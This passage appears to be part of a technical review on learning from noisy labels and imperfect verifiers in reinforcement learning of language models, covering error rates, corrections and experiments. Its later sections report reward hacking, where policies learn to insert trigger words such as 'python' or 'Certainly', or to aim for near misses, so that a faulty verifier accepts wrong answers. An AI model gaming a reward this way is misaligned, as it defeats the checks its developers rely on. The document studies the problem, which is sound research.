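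The right rule disagrees at rate η, so noise leaves it in first place but brings its rivals closer. Without noise, a rule that is wrong 10 percent of the time disagrees with 10 percent more labels than the right one does. That gap falls to 7 points at η = 0.15 and to 1 point at η = 0.45. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap one-tenth as wide takes about 100 times as many. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, states the resulting guarantee. To choose among N rules and end up with an error below ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to have this many examples:

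m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²J²)

For a million rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 7,100 examples at J = 0.7 and 350,000 at J = 0.1. With perfect labels, about 170 would be enough, since a single disagreement eliminates a rule. Angluin and Laird mention a tighter bound by Laird, so the figures for noisy labels are higher than necessary, but the number of examples still rises steeply as J approaches 0.

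Natarajan and colleagues prove a guarantee for unequal rates with an error term proportional to (1 + |α − β|)/J. Swapping α and β doesn't change this term, so the bound gives no reason to prefer one direction of error. For a given J, the term is smallest when the two rates are equal. At J = 0.7, it is 1.3 times as large when all the errors go one way, and reaching the same guarantee would take about 1.7 times as much data. Because this is an upper bound, the actual effect of lopsided errors may be smaller.

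Their experiments show how much the amount of data matters. On an artificial problem with two cleanly separated classes, the corrected loss reached 98.5 percent accuracy with 40 percent of the labels in each class flipped. On 768 diabetes records with the same noise, it reached 65.9 percent, about what a model would get by always giving the more common answer. They also flipped 30 percent of the positive labels and 10 percent of the negative ones, but didn't test the reverse, so we can't tell from their results which direction is worse.

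### When every criticism is true

Some labellers make only one kind of error. A careful reviewer might report only faults that they can demonstrate, and have no time to look for all of them. Then α = 0, every criticism is true, and a lack of criticism doesn't prove that the work is free of faults. This is the problem of learning from positive and unlabelled examples. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) encountered it in a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. The database listed thousands of proteins that belonged in it and none that didn't, but a protein missing from it might have been overlooked.

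With α = 0, the general equation becomes:

P(flawed | x) = P(flagged | x) / (1 − β)

The developer trains a model to tell flagged outputs from unflagged ones, then divides its scores by 1 − β. To estimate 1 − β, Elkan and Noto average the model's scores over flagged examples that it didn't see in training. In an artificial test with a true value of 0.2, they got 0.1928 from only 20 such examples. Their derivation assumes that anything resembling a flagged example is certain to be flawed. If some sound outputs look just like flawed ones, the estimate of 1 − β is too low and the critic flags too often.

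They also propose counting each unflagged output as partly flawed. Suppose β = 0.3 and the model gives an unflagged output a flag probability of 0.35. The probability that the output is flawed was 0.5 before the labeller looked at it, and the lack of a flag lowers that to 0.23. The output enters training twice, as a flawed example with weight 0.23 and as a sound one with weight 0.77. The lack of a flag is therefore weak evidence of soundness, and treating it as proof would train the critic to miss the flaws that the labeller missed.

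The same method works for a labeller that makes only false criticisms, with the classes swapped. All its approvals are correct and only its criticisms are doubtful, so P(sound | x) = P(passed | x)/(1 − α). The rule-based mathematics checker, with α = 0.104 and β = 0, is an example. A developer could treat the answers it accepts as correct and those it rejects as unlabelled.

All this depends on what Elkan and Noto call the "selected completely at random" assumption, that the labeller is equally likely to catch every flaw. Reviewers surely catch obvious flaws more often than subtle ones. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* deals with this kind of bias. It notes that existing methods either require an estimate of how likely the labeller is to catch each case or make overly restrictive assumptions about how the labeller works.

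### Putting a price on each error

Even a critic with perfect probabilities needs a cut-off, and even odds is the right choice only if the two errors are equally bad. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the textbook answer to the question of which error is worse: assign each a cost, then choose the verdict with the lower expected cost. If correct verdicts cost nothing, the critic should flag when:

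p > cost of a false criticism / (cost of a false criticism + cost of a missed error)

If a missed error is four times as harmful as a false criticism, the critic should flag any output with more than a 0.2 probability of error, including many that are probably sound. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

Random label errors therefore affect the critic's verdicts in the same way as changing the relative weight of missed errors and false criticisms. If both rates are below 0.5, the implied weight of a missed error relative to a false criticism is (0.5 − β)/(0.5 − α). A critic trained on labels with α = 0.3 and β = 0 behaves as if a missed error were 2.5 times as bad as a false criticism, and one trained with α = 0 and β = 0.3 behaves as if a false criticism were 2.5 times as bad as a missed error. A labeller that often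 invents faults could improve an uncorrected critic's verdicts if missed errors are worse, though a developer would do better to choose the cut-off deliberately.

Elkan warns that it is easy to write down costs that contradict each other. A well-known dataset of German loan applications assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. But the bank ends up with the same money after either refusal, so the two costs should be equal. Developers can make the same mistake with critics. Suppose every flag leads to a recheck that costs 1 and always finds the truth, while a missed error costs 3. A true criticism also costs 1, because someone has to do the recheck. The critic should then flag when the probability of an error is above one-third, but a developer who assigned true criticisms a cost of 0 would set the cut-off at one-quarter.

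His advice is to learn the probabilities from the data as they stand and apply the costs afterwards. With noisy labels, this means flagging when P(flagged | x) exceeds α + Jt, where t is the cut-off that the costs imply. This rule doesn't supply the costs. A bank can work them out from its accounts, but when a verdict is used to train another model, its cost is its effect on that model, which a developer can find out only by experiment.

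### Errors that depend on the output

The ranking is guaranteed to be right only if α and β are the same for every output. It is more realistic to assume that they vary. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of blurry X-rays, which doctors mislabel more often than clear ones. The paper requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1 for every input, so that each label still carries some information, but the ranking can still be wrong under that condition. Suppose one output has an obvious fault with p = 0.6, and the labeller misses such faults 10 percent of the time. Another has a subtle fault with p = 0.9, and the labeller misses those 60 percent of the time. With no false criticisms, the flag probabilities are 0.54 and 0.36, so the critic ranks the first output as more suspect even though it is less likely to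 have a fault.

A critic can also learn the wrong rule. Angluin and Laird give an example that, applied to feedback, involves two kinds of output that are both always flawed. The first kind makes up 10 percent of the data, and the labeller misses its flaw 60 percent of the time. The second makes up the other 90 percent, and the labeller misses its flaw 48 percent of the time. The correct rule, "both are flawed", disagrees with 49.2 percent of the labels, while the wrong rule, "only the second is flawed", disagrees with 47.2 percent. Because the wrong rule fits the labels better, more data would make the critic more likely to learn it.

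Diochnos describes a milder case, *Massart noise*, in which every example has its own error rate but all the rates stay below one-half. Most labels are then right for every kind of output, so the correct rule still fits best, although the noise may change how uncertain cases are ranked. Concentrated errors are much more dangerous. In another of his examples, an adversary who chooses which labels to flip can raise the learner's error rate to 10 percent by flipping only slightly more than 5 percent of them. The adversary picks groups that make up about 10 percent of the data and flips just over half of the labels in each. Random errors at the same overall rate would leave most labels correct in every large group.

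A labeller with a systematic error can mislead a critic even without an adversary. If the labeller passes most of the flawed answers in one format, a critic that can recognise the format will learn to accept those answers, however high the labeller's average J. Likewise, the critic will learn to reject sound answers in a format where the labeller wrongly criticises most of them.

These results also assume that the mix of outputs stays the same. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), for instance, corruption changes the labels but leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. A policy in training changes that distribution with every update, so a blind spot that was rare when the critic was trained may become more common.

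## If reward errors are random, does their direction matter?

Rad and colleagues analyse how random reward errors affect a policy during GRPO training. In their model, Youden's J determines whether the policy improves, and the direction of the errors affects only how fast. Which direction leads to slower improvement depends on whether the policy is mostly right or mostly wrong.

### From rewards to learning speed

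Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. The verifier rewards a right answer with probability 1 − α and a wrong one with probability β, so the average reward is:

q = (1 − α)(1 − p) + βp = (1 − α) − Jp

Each reward is 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a very large group, GRPO's mean and standard deviation are q and σ, so a right answer gets an average advantage of Jp/σ and a wrong one gets −J(1 − p)/σ, a difference of J/σ.

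A training step turns this difference into a change in p. Rad and colleagues treat the choice between a right and a wrong answer as a single number that the sigmoid function converts into p. The expected step in that number is proportional to p(1 − p) times J/σ, because GRPO needs answers of both kinds to compare. Converting the step back into a change in p brings in another factor of p(1 − p), so:

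dp/dt = −η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]²

Here η is the learning rate. Every factor after the minus sign is positive except J, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above 0, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards 0. If J is 0, the policy drifts without improving. If J is below 0, the share of wrong answers grows towards 1. As long as J is above 0, noisy and perfect rewards lead to the same endpoint at different speeds, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". The exception is a prompt that the policy never answers correctly. Then p = 1, and the equation gives no change even with a perfect verifier.

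This version has one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer. With many kinds of each, the speed also depends on how concentrated the policy's answers are, but that factor scales the effects of both types of error equally.

### The commoner answer matters more

Suppose one verifier makes only false criticisms, with α = 0.7, and another only misses errors, with β = 0.7. Both have J = 0.3, but their values of J/σ differ:

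| Share of wrong answers (p) | Perfect verifier | α = 0.7, β = 0 | α = 0, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.872 | 2.99 | 1.56 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.128 | 2.99 | 0.68 | 1.56 |

When most answers are wrong, the verifier that makes only false criticisms rewards about 4 percent of answers, all of them right. Because the rewards barely vary, σ is small, and dividing by it magnifies each reward. The verifier that misses errors rewards 74 percent of answers, most of them wrong, so σ is large and the right answers hardly stand out. When most answers are right, the comparison reverses. At equal rates, the more harmful random error is the one that affects the more common kind of answer.

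The two verifiers have equal error rates but make very different numbers of errors. Out of 1,000 answers at p = 0.872, the first makes about 90 false criticisms and the second misses about 610 errors. If the second missed only 90, its J/σ would be 2.17, compared with 1.56 for the first. When a policy is mostly wrong, false criticisms therefore do more harm than the same number of missed errors, because they remove a large share of the policy's few deserved rewards.

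The difference almost disappears when errors are rare. Ten false criticisms per 1,000 answers lower J/σ from 2.99 to 2.86, and ten missed errors lower it to 2.87. If a small share n of all rewards is wrong, J/σ falls by a fraction of about n/(2p(1 − p)), whichever direction the errors go. A developer with a fairly accurate verifier and purely random errors could therefore count the wrong rewards and ignore their direction.

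### Testing the formula on Python problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. They checked each program correctly, then changed rewards at random, at rates they chose. The model wrote eight programs per problem and trained for 1,410 steps with no penalty for moving away from its starting point. They ran each setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems, where the model scored about 12.8 percent before training.

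The table lists their final accuracies next to the learning speeds the formula gives at p = 0.872, the initial share of wrong answers. For groups of eight, the speed is J times the average standard deviation within a group, divided by σ².

| Error rates | J | Speed, very large groups | Speed, groups of eight | Groups with all rewards equal | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 0 | 1.0 | 2.99 | 2.26 | 33% | 20.8% |
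| α = 0.1, β = 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 6% | 18.6% |
| α = 0.7, β = 0 | 0.3 | 1.56 | 0.75 | 73% | 16.0% |
| α = 0, β = 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 9% | 14.6% |

The two verifiers with J = 0.3 finish in the order that J/σ predicts. But the large-group formula predicts that the verifier with α = 0.7 will train the model about as fast as the one with J = 0.7, and the model gained only 3.2 points with the former, compared with 5.8 with the latter. Group size probably explains much of this gap. With α = 0.7, about 73 percent of groups at the start contain no rewarded answer, so they give GRPO no training signal. Adjusting the formula for groups of eight puts all four settings in the right order. It also reduces the predicted advantage of false criticisms over missed errors from more than 100 percent to about 25 percent, though larger groups should increase it again.

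The experimental gap between these two errors is small, about eight of the 594 problems, for one model and one pair of settings. Rad and colleagues nevertheless say missed errors are "especially dangerous", and Gupta and Joshi repeat the finding that they do more harm at equal J. The formula supports this only while the policy is mostly wrong. No setting got above 21 percent accuracy, so the experiment couldn't show whether false criticisms do more harm when the policy is mostly right. Repeating the comparison with a model that starts at 87 percent accuracy would test that directly.

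Rad and colleagues also present the gap as consistent with the late-training rates in their theory, but those rates imply the opposite. When the verifier rejects no right answers, p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. When it rejects some, p falls only in proportion to 1/t. The verifier that only misses errors should therefore do better late in training, but it did worse in the experiment.

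The model and the experiment are still compatible, because the runs ended long before the late phase. In the simplest version of the model, both verifiers would take a policy from 12.8 to 87.2 percent accuracy in exactly the same time. The policy trained with the verifier that makes false criticisms would be more accurate until then, and the one trained with the verifier that misses errors would be more accurate afterwards. This holds for a single prompt, but 12.8 percent is an average over prompts that the policy may almost always or almost never solve.

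The other settings tested the sign of J. At J = 0, accuracy ended at 13.4 percent, close to where it began. At J = −0.1, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, it fell to 0.16 percent. This is a very fast decline for a J so near zero, and Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer programs that ran past the length limit. Such programs earn no reward even when their approach is right, which would add false criticisms and push J lower.

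### A penalty for straying changes the endpoint

Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the penalty pulls p back towards the reference model's share of wrong answers, p_ref. Training settles at a share p* where the pull balances the push from the rewards. Leaving out the factor for how concentrated the answers are:

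λ [log(p_ref / (1 − p_ref)) − log(p* / (1 − p*))] = η (J/σ) p*(1 − p*)

λ is the penalty strength. If J is above 0, the policy ends up better than the reference but still makes some errors. If J = 0, it returns to the reference. If J is below 0, it ends up worse than the reference but no longer collapses completely.

Because J/σ appears in this balance, the direction of the errors now affects the final accuracy as well as the speed. Suppose the reference model is right half the time, and the penalty holds a policy trained with perfect rewards at 90 percent accuracy. The policy settles at 88 percent with a missed-error rate of β = 0.3 and no false criticisms, and at 82 percent with a false-criticism rate of α = 0.3 and no missed errors. False criticisms do more harm because the policy is mostly right by then.

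This may resolve a disagreement about whether random noise does permanent damage. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), by El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, proves that noisy rewards lead to a strictly worse policy. Gupta and Joshi point out that its experiments used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. Random flips lowered scores in those experiments by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The experiments also left out clipping, GRPO's usual limit on how far one update can move the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noise by about 6 points, so part of the loss may come from the training setup.

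### Flipping rewards in both directions

Other experiments flip the rewards for right and wrong answers at the same rate. They show how much random noise training can tolerate, but they can't show which direction of error is worse.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that compares each reward with a separate model's estimate instead of with the rest of a group. They flipped rewards question by question, so every answer to an affected question got the wrong reward. When they flipped the rewards for 40 percent of questions, J was only 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent with perfect rewards. Training failed when they flipped the rewards for 50 percent of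 questions, which makes J 0.

Lv and colleagues argue that flipping individual answers would matter even less. In their example, the verifier rewards only some of the right answers to a question, and the policy still learns from the rewarded ones, just more slowly. But this example includes only false criticisms, and individual flips would also reward some wrong answers.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that flipping rewards for individual answers does more harm than flipping them for whole groups of answers. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, sampling 16 answers per problem and rewarding each answer by the share of three unit tests it passed. The model's best score was 0.900 without noise. With a 10 percent flip rate, it was 0.891 for group flips and 0.864 for individual flips. The group figure averages six runs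 and the individual figure only two, but the three conditions ranked in the same order for a second model, GLM4 9B.

GRPO's reward normalisation may explain this. Flipping every reward in a group changes the sign of each advantage but not its size, so a flip rate of f multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2f. Individual flips shrink the average reward gap between right and wrong answers by the same factor, but they can also increase the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. For a policy with 12.8 percent accuracy and rewards of 0 or 1, flipping 10 percent of groups lowers the speed from 2.99 without flips to 2.39, while flipping 10 percent of individual rewards lowers it to 1.99. At 50 percent accuracy, both kinds of flip would lower the speed equally.

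Whole-group flips had little measurable effect up to fairly high rates:

| Share of groups flipped | Average score late in training | Change from no noise (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 points (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 points (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 points (−13.1 to −3.8) |

The intervals don't rule out a real loss in performance at 20 percent noise, and they reflect only the variation between training runs on the same 90 validation problems. At 40 percent noise, the chance that a single program passed all its tests peaked at 0.756, compared with 0.814 without noise. The chance that at least one of 16 programs passed peaked at 0.894 in both cases. The policy trained with noise could evidently still produce correct solutions, but did so less reliably.

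Plesner and colleagues varied α and β separately in 25 combinations, but their method can't show whether the direction of the errors matters. For each group, they randomly decided whether to reject every right result and, separately, whether to accept every wrong one. If only one of these happens, all the rewards in the group become equal and GRPO learns nothing about correctness. If both happen, all the advantages reverse. Swapping α and β doesn't change the probability of either outcome, so any difference between the swapped settings is essentially due to chance.

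The mirrored settings give a rough idea of how large chance differences can be. The score was 0.860 with α = 0.5 and β = 0.15, and 0.886 with the rates swapped. These are single runs, whereas Rad and colleagues averaged five, but the 2.6-point difference is still a reason for caution about their 1.3-point gap.

Gupta and Joshi credit Plesner and colleagues with advising that precision be prioritised, which for a verifier means avoiding missed errors. The current version of the paper does not give that advice. In one of its experiments, language models replaced the unit tests, and the policy peaked at 0.704 with a small judge and 0.871 with a larger one. Both judges accepted over 90 percent of correct answers, and the small one had lower precision. But each judge assessed answers from its own policy, and the judges differ in more than their error rates. Plesner and colleagues therefore decline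 to conclude that missed errors are intrinsically more harmful.

### Why some training runs tolerate more noise

A noise rate that is harmless in one study can ruin training in another. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0 percent on MATH-500 when rewards were flipped on 30 percent of questions. J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was still 0.4, so Rad and colleagues' model would predict slow learning, not collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning.

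Another experiment in the same paper rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases, such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.2 percent before the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space. If rewards that ignore correctness can produce most of the gain, the gain under 40 percent noise is weak evidence of how well the model learned from noisy verdicts, because much of the improvement came from abilities it already had.

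*Mirage or Method?* (2025) distinguishes between models that already fit the task and models that don't. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both improved on tasks that suited them, but Llama did not improve in mathematics, and neither model improved on hard logic problems. So tolerance of reward noise seems to depend on the combination of model and task. Plesner and colleagues' Llama results fit this view. Llama-3.1-8B did not collapse on Python problems, and its best scores ranged from 0.643 to 0.678 across the noise rates they tried, compared with 0.658 without noise.

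Some of the apparent tolerance for random reward errors may come from memorized test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that the gains Qwen2.5 models make with noisy or random rewards do not carry over to two other open model families, Llama and OLMo. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark whose problems had not leaked into the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Lv and colleagues tested a related Qwen model on MATH-500, so their scores may also partly reflect recall. The cause isn't settled, since other researchers attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping or to the strength of the model.

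The noise can also be milder than the stated error rate suggests. Plesner and colleagues kept a penalty of 0.25 for answers without a proper code block and never flipped it. Even with half of all groups flipped, the model's average best score rose from 0.487 before training to 0.599, possibly just because it learned to format its answers. Similarly, Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm, reports that a significant portion of the labels were right in training data that earlier work had called 100 percent incorrect. With a stricter procedure for producing wrong labels, the loss in test accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 9 percent.

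Training length also matters. Lv and colleagues' scores levelled off within 150 steps, which gave most of the noisy runs time to catch up. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was still rising when training stopped, so any delay lowered the final score. Noise will tend to look harmful in a study that stops early, even if it only slows learning.

The training method may contribute too. Suppose a weak model gets every answer to a question wrong and a flip rewards them all. The flip has no effect under GRPO because the rewards are equal. PPO compares each reward with the expected reward, which is probably low, so it makes all the wrong answers more likely. Updates from other questions should cancel this on average, but a model with few right answers has little signal to outweigh the random updates. This could be one reason Llama did so badly with PPO, although neither study tested it.

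### Correcting the rewards

A developer who knows the error rates can correct rewards in much the same way as labels. The backward correction replaces each reward r with:

(r − β) / J

With α = 0.7 and β = 0, a reward of 1 becomes 3.33 and a reward of 0 stays at 0. With α = 0 and β = 0.7, a reward of 1 stays at 1 and a reward of 0 becomes −2.33. As with the corrected losses for labels, the rewards are right on average, but individual rewards become more extreme as J shrinks, which makes each update noisier.

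GRPO would cancel this correction if the developer applied it directly to the rewards, because subtracting the same number from every reward and dividing by J doesn't change how many standard deviations each reward lies from the group's mean. Gupta and Joshi explain that this is why both *Noise-corrected GRPO* and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) make their corrections after GRPO has normalised the rewards.

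Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction that needs only the false-criticism rate, α. If accepted answers get a weight of α and rejected ones get −(1 − α), right answers average 0 and wrong ones average −J. The miss rate, β, affects the size of the push against wrong answers but not its direction, so the developer doesn't need to know it. To estimate α during training, Cai and colleagues send about 10 percent of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects to a small model for a second opinion.

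This makes false criticisms the easier error to correct in practice. They occur only among answers the verifier has rejected, and in mathematics most wrong rejections come from causes such as unusual formatting. In Cai and colleagues' test with false criticisms that depended on format, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. Leaving noise uncorrected also damaged abilities outside the task. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

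Gains are smaller with real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi put the gains from Cai and colleagues' methods at 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of learned reward models from a labelled sample, corrected for them, and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics. In tests with artificial noise, Llama-3.2-1B scored higher with their correction than with perfect rewards. They suggest that the noise may have kept the model from overfitting its training problems, although ordinary variation between runs could also explain the result.

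Lv and colleagues tried a cruder repair that needs no error rates. When a reward model gave an answer a low score, they added a small bonus if its reasoning contained the phrases from their earlier experiment. On open-ended questions, using a reward model with 65 percent accuracy had led to results 25 points worse than using one with 85 percent accuracy. The bonus cut that gap to 8 points. It offsets false criticisms but also goes to answers that deserved their low scores. The researchers did not try to lower the scores of answers the reward model had overrated, because they had no good way to decide how large the deduction should be.

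The backward and forward corrections both assume random errors. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes. No one has tested either correction in a setting where the policy could learn to produce the errors that the verifier misses.

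## When does a missed error do lasting damage?

A missed error does lasting damage when the policy can learn to reproduce whatever makes the verifier accept wrong answers. If a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain word, the policy gets more reward by using that word. More of its wrong answers then contain the word, and the miss rate β rises. If a word or format instead triggers false criticism, the policy gets more reward by avoiding it, so the verifier makes the error less often and the false-criticism rate α falls.

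Suppose a verifier's only mistake is to accept every wrong answer that contains a certain word. The policy gets 20 percent of its answers right, and the word appears in 10 percent of right and wrong answers alike, so β, the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, starts at 0.1. Answers with the word always earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0.2 on average, so training makes the word more common. As the word spreads, β rises towards 1, until every answer earns the same reward and GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. Accuracy then stays roughly where it was when the word took over. If the verifier instead rejected every right answer that contained the word, the policy would start to drop it. Once the word was gone, the verifier would make no more mistakes and training would continue normally.

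### Arithmetic with a faulty verifier

Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error on sums of three to six decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four answers per problem. A program generated new problems at every step, so the models couldn't memorise the answers. It also supplied the right answers, so the researchers could track true accuracy alongside the faulty reward. They set the difficulty so that both models would start at about 20 percent accuracy and reach about 90 percent with a perfect verifier.

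They then gave the verifier one fault at a time. The table lists the models' accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
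| Rejects right answers that lack the mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false criticisms mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected answers with the formula mark, the models first stopped using the mark and then learned arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect verifier. But not every run caught up within 500 steps. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its right answers at random, more than twice its loss when the verifier accepted half of its wrong ones. This fits the formula for random errors, in which false criticisms do more harm once a policy is mostly right. Qwen, however, lost slightly more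 when the verifier accepted wrong answers.

Systematic missed errors did much more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, β rose to almost 1 by about step 50 at either tolerance. Nearly every answer then earned a reward, and accuracy levelled off far below the level a perfect verifier would have produced. With "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and otherwise reasoned mostly correctly, but they also stopped improving early. Their earlier gains may not have been mainly in arithmetic. Untrained Qwen's accuracy rises from 20.6 to 53.3 percent when sampling is less random, so training may largely have made its answers more consistent.

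The "python" fault caused a collapse. The models learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. For the sum 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637, one answer was −33.0534. Even with 16 tries per problem, Qwen solved only 4.0 percent of the problems at least once after the "python" training, compared with 90.0 percent after the "Certainly" training.

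Youden's J doesn't predict this collapse. In Rad and colleagues' model of random errors, a policy gets worse only if J is negative. The "python" verifier never rejects a right answer, so α = 0 and J = 1 − β, which can't fall below 0. The policy probably collapses anyway because a language model settles on a style before it reaches an answer. Writing code guarantees a reward of 1, so training reinforces that style even if the policy gets far fewer sums right with it.

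The same pattern appeared in repeat runs with three random seeds, with two other versions of the training method and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions behaved differently. It never wrote "python", so that fault had no effect. But tolerance for near misses, which had only caused plateaus in the other models, made its accuracy fall at every threshold except the smallest, 0.01 percent. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already give nearly correct answers, so rewarding them encouraged no further improvement, though that would explain a plateau better than a decline.

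### What separates a plateau from a collapse

Call the feature that makes the verifier err a *trigger*. Egashira and colleagues predict its effect from two quantities measured before training: how often it appears and its *conditional advantage*, which shows whether answers with the trigger tend to be better or worse than the rest. To calculate conditional advantage, they score the untrained policy's answers with a perfect verifier, work out each answer's GRPO advantage, and average over the answers that contain the trigger:

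C(t) = (1 / |Sₜ|) Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in Sₜ

Sₜ is the set of answers that contain trigger t, and A*(y) is the advantage that answer y would have with correct rewards. In a group with two right and two wrong answers, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The trigger's conditional advantage is +0.33 if it appears in both right answers and one wrong one, and −0.33 if it appears in one right answer and both wrong ones.

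To test the prediction, the researchers drew 9,216 answers from an untrained model and picked out three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of them. They trained 51 models, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing one particular phrase. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
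| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage occur naturally in correct addition. They spread as the model learned to add, and accuracy then levelled off. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model that earned rewards for it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same negative conditional advantage as "Reason step by" but was less than half as common, and the model learned arithmetic without it.

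In the last two cases, the outcome seems to depend on whether the policy first learns to cheat or to do the sums. Using a trigger raises the average reward by 0.8 when accuracy is 20 percent, but by only 0.1 when it is 90 percent. A policy that seldom produces the trigger may learn to do the sums first, leaving little extra reward to gain from cheating.

The prediction requires both quantities, but the four examples don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary that the loss follows the product of the two. The product is larger for "to the result" than for "add the first" or "reason step by", yet "reason step by" did by far the most damage. The experiment also left out phrases that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of answers, so it can't show how rare a harmful trigger must be before developers can safely ignore it.

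A lower starting miss rate can lead to worse training. In a related experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the verifier that accepted near misses, so that it accepted errors only above the right answer or only below it. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo.

With a tolerance of 10 percent, the full accepted range for the sum whose answer is 79.637 runs from 71.67 to 87.60. A policy that aims for the right answer and makes small mistakes earns a reward every time, so it gains nothing by being more precise. If the verifier accepts only errors above the right answer, the range runs from 79.637 to 87.60, and the same policy loses its reward whenever its answer is slightly low. The safest target is then about 83.6, so training rewards a consistent upward bias.

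### Missed errors that the policy can't exploit

A systematic missed error may do no lasting damage if it is hard for the model to exploit. In another of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the verifier accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range. In most settings, β stayed below 0.3 and learning was only delayed. β rose to about 0.5 with wider ranges, and ranges around 300 did more harm because the models' answers naturally settled near that length.

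A trigger also loses much of its effect if it doesn't always work. When "python" fooled the verifier 80 percent of the time, training was very slow but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the policy didn't exploit the trigger and learned almost normally. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but conditional advantage depends on correct rewards, so the verifier's error rate doesn't change it. A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer with the trigger earned only 0.5 on average, while a right answer always earned 1.

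Missed errors in ordinary software tests can persist and still do little measurable damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks with two sets of tests. The original set had about three tests per task and passed many faulty programs. The stricter set had about 105 per task. Zhang trained each version for 400 steps with five random seeds and fixed the main comparison in advance.

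The average training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the stricter ones. On 292 other tasks, though, the model trained with the stricter tests was only 0.20 points more accurate, with a 90 percent interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests stayed nearly flat, at 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last. Two other models trained for 800 steps showed no growth in this share either, although the check on one of them could easily have missed a modest rise.

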